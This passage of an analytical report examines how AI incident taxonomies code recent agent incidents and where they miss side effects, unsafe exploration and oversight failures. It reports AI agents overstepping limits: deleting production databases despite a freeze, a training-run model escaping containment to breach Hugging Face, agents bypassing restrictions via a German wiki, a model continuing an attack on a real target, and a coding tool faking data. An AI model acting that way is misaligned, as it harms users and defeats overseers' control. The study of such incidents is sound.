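| CSETv1, autonomy | Autonomy2 | Autonomy2 | Autonomy1 | Autonomy1 or Autonomy2 |
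| GMF, failure | Generalization Failure | Unsafe Exposure or Access, if broad enough | Unsafe Exposure or Access, if broad enough | No clear match among the visible tags |
| MIT, subdomain | Published: 7.3 | Published: 7.3 | 7.1 or 7.3 | 7.1 or 7.3 |
| MIT, entity and intent | Published: AI, Unintentional | Published: AI, Unintentional | AI, Unintentional | AI, Unintentional |
| MIT, timing | Published: Post-deployment | Published: Post-deployment | Unclear, as one model was unreleased | Pre-deployment |
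| Generative AI failure modes | Outside its scope | Failure of safety guardrails | Failure of safety guardrails | Failure of safety guardrails |
| AIAAIC | Harm only | Harm only | Harm only | No clear harm to code |
| OECD form, AI's relation to the incident | System did not act when it should have, human error | Direct cause | Direct cause, human error | Direct cause or "Other", as a hazard |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious (death) | Doubtful | Disputed | Not serious |
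| EU, Code of Practice | Outside its scope | Probably outside its scope | Free-text root cause, if reportable | Internal record at most |
| California and New York | Outside their scope | No injury | No injury, deception uncertain | No injury |

The Uber and Replit records have the same published MIT codes in every field, although one concerns a fatal crash and the other a deleted database. Both are coded "Lack of capability or robustness", "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment", so a reader who filters by these codes can't separate them.

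The Uber record's timing code is debatable. MIT's definition of deployment points to "Pre-deployment" for a test car, but one article in the record mentions that Uber had been picking up passengers in Tempe, so "Post-deployment" is also defensible. The choice matters because someone who looks for exploration accidents only in the pre-deployment records will miss any that the classifier coded as "Post-deployment".

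The AI Incident Database lists CSETv0 and GMF among the taxonomies applied to the Uber crash, but the incident's page shows no answers from either. The page for the Hugging Face intrusion shows no taxonomy, so a reader who filters the archive by any cause code would miss one of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026. This is a coverage problem, and adding a missing code to a taxonomy would make no difference until somebody codes the record.

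### How each problem disappears

Side effects mostly disappear from the record because annotators file them under codes that also cover other problems. In 2021 an annotator would probably have coded the Hugging Face intrusion as "Specification", the same code used for reward hacking. Today MIT's 7.1 is a plausible choice, but so is 7.3, which already contains the Replit deletion and the Uber crash.

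The gym booking may be a clearer example of a side effect than either agent event in the table. If the user wanted only a place in a class, the objective didn't mention the other member's position on the waiting list, and the agent damaged that position while pursuing its goal. The incident has a record, and its title describes the damage, but no code in any of these sets identifies it as a side effect.

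Whether unsafe exploration gets recorded depends more on whether the database accepts the event as an incident. Of the four events, only the training run is a plausible example of unsafe exploration, and it seems to have no incident ID. An editor could reasonably refuse to assign one, since nobody appears to have been harmed and it isn't obvious that anyone nearly was. The editor could still add the source as an "issue", the AIID's term for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event. But the taxonomies classify incidents, so an issue would not add to any count of causes.

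Even if an editor admitted the event, no code set has a code for exploration. OpenAI doesn't call it exploration either. The company treats any behaviour that gets around restrictions as "misalignment", a broad term for systems that act against their developers' intentions. An annotator who relied on that word would have good reason to choose "Specification" or 7.1, even though the reward signal had penalised the behaviour. OpenAI's own report is the most informative source available and contains the facts she needs, but its wording would lead her towards another code.

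All four events involve an oversight failure, and the sources describe it: a driver was watching a show, a freeze did not prevent changes, the developer missed an attack for days, and a training run continued when it should have stopped. Yet neither of the two records with published MIT codes has a code for oversight. The classifier entered "AI" in the entity field for both.

The OECD form does better because the person filling it in could record the Uber driver's and OpenAI's parts as "human error". That person would still have to explain the Replit freeze in their own words, because the problem there was a control that failed, not an inattentive supervisor.

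### Does free text make up for the codes?

A defender of short code lists could argue that this matters little, because the AIID keeps the full text of each source in an archive that anyone can download and search. A reader looking for oversight failures can search for words that describe them, without waiting for someone to design a code.

The editors' descriptions are a poor place to look. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to keep them short, leave out taxonomy terms that don't help a general reader, and avoid speculating about motives or making technical claims that the sources don't establish. This makes the descriptions easier to read and more reliable, but it removes many of the words a researcher would search for.

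In a small test of the three existing descriptions, none contained "side effect", "oversight" or "monitor", or any word beginning with "supervis" or "explor". The 100-character Uber description states only that a car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and doesn't mention that the car had a safety driver. The Replit description mentions the "repeated instructions not to make changes", so a reader who thought to search for "instructions" would find it.

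Some descriptions record a distinction that no field can. In two incidents from 2026, models made by the AI company Anthropic reached real companies during cybersecurity tests. One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real, while the other stopped. This difference is important for judging how well the models' own restraint works, but a reader has to read both descriptions to find it and can't count how many other models stopped.

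Searching the full source texts returns more matches, including more irrelevant ones. A search for "oversight" correctly returns the Uber incident, but the matching article uses the word about Arizona officials who had promised to regulate self-driving cars lightly. Similarly, a search for "experiment" matches Fortune's description of Lemkin's trial of the Replit agent, but it was Lemkin who was experimenting, not the agent.

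In an invented example, 40 of 1,600 incidents are oversight failures, and a search word appears in the sources for 80% of these and 10% of the rest. Searching for that word returns 32 oversight failures and 156 other incidents, and misses 8 oversight failures. Only about one result in six is relevant. The list is useful to someone with a few days to read it, but the total of 188 is almost no guide to how common oversight failures are.

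Automatic text matching, at least as the database uses it, does not solve the problem either. The Replit page's list of supposedly similar incidents, matched by wording, includes a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. An editor manually added a much better match, an incident in which Google's Gemini coding tool reportedly deleted a user's files. Such links help readers find related cases, but Atherton and McGregor warn that a link does not prove a common cause.

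The wording also varies within the OECD's monitor, which collects incidents from the news automatically and adds short texts written by AI. Its summary in *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) mentions concerns about "control and oversight", while *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "reliability and safeguards". A search for "oversight" would find the first summary but not the second, although a control failed in both events.

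The monitor also has coded fields. Its entry on an agent that deleted another company's data, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has codes for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the system's task. It also lists the AI principles at stake, such as safety. None of these fields records why the agent deleted the data.

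Free text works best when someone reads it and applies a defined code to it, by hand or with a language model, but that person must first write the code that is missing from the set.

### Were these events rare before agents?

Another possible explanation for the missing codes is that unsafe exploration and side effects hardly ever happened outside laboratories in 2021, so the code sets of that year had no code for the first and only broad ones for the second. A translation system can produce a bad translation, but it can't delete a database or break into another company. If so, the older code sets covered real incidents reasonably well until AI systems became able to take actions.

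The AIID's records from 2026 include reports of agents deleting an engineer's live database, about 48,000 project files, and most of the files in a founder's home directory. Earlier systems mostly lacked the permissions to do this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a reason to expect more such incidents. Models that work on a task for a long time are persistent, which gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI let some of its staff use such a model, then paused access after finding new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

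The view is least convincing for oversight failure. The Uber driver stopped watching the road in 2018, years before coding agents existed. The testing company that wrongly accused immigrants of cheating in English exams had staff who were supposed to check its software. CSET's students gave 16 incidents the "Assurance" code in 2021. Agents may have made oversight failures more frequent or more damaging, but enough had already happened to justify a code.

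The view is partly right about side effects. Starbucks' scheduling software made workers' hours erratic, and navigation apps sent drivers towards a wildfire, so systems without much autonomy could cause side effects. But the designers had far fewer examples of a system that directly destroyed something while carrying out a task. Although a separate code might have had few entries in 2021, it would have given researchers a baseline to compare with the incidents of 2026. The easiest way to get that baseline now is to recode the old records.

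It is unknown whether exploration accidents were rare, since few that happen inside companies would reach the AIID. Amodei and colleagues were already discussing the danger in 2016, but research on a danger doesn't show how often it occurs. The September training run shows that a system can reach outside its training environment while it is still learning, but not how many earlier systems did so unnoticed or undisclosed.

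The number of events depends on how many agents are in use as well as the risk from each one. If 1,000 companies each use one agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of deleting important data in a year, the expected number of deletions is 10. If 100,000 companies use the same agent, the expected number is 1,000, although the agent is no more dangerous than before. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without a figure for how much people use the systems, and nobody has published such a figure for agents.

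Disclosure also affects the trend. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* covers agents linked to OpenAI that made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki and used it to coordinate and share answers. The database dates the incident to 24 May 2026, but the first reports appeared in September. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI disputes that this was hacking.

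The company also argues that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. It has promised a disclosure framework. If it and other developers start to publish more of these events, the archive will record more of them even if they become less common.

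A search of the AIID in July or August 2026 would have returned no record of the wiki incident, although the agents had been editing the site since May. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a lack of records "is not evidence that a sector or country has no incidents".
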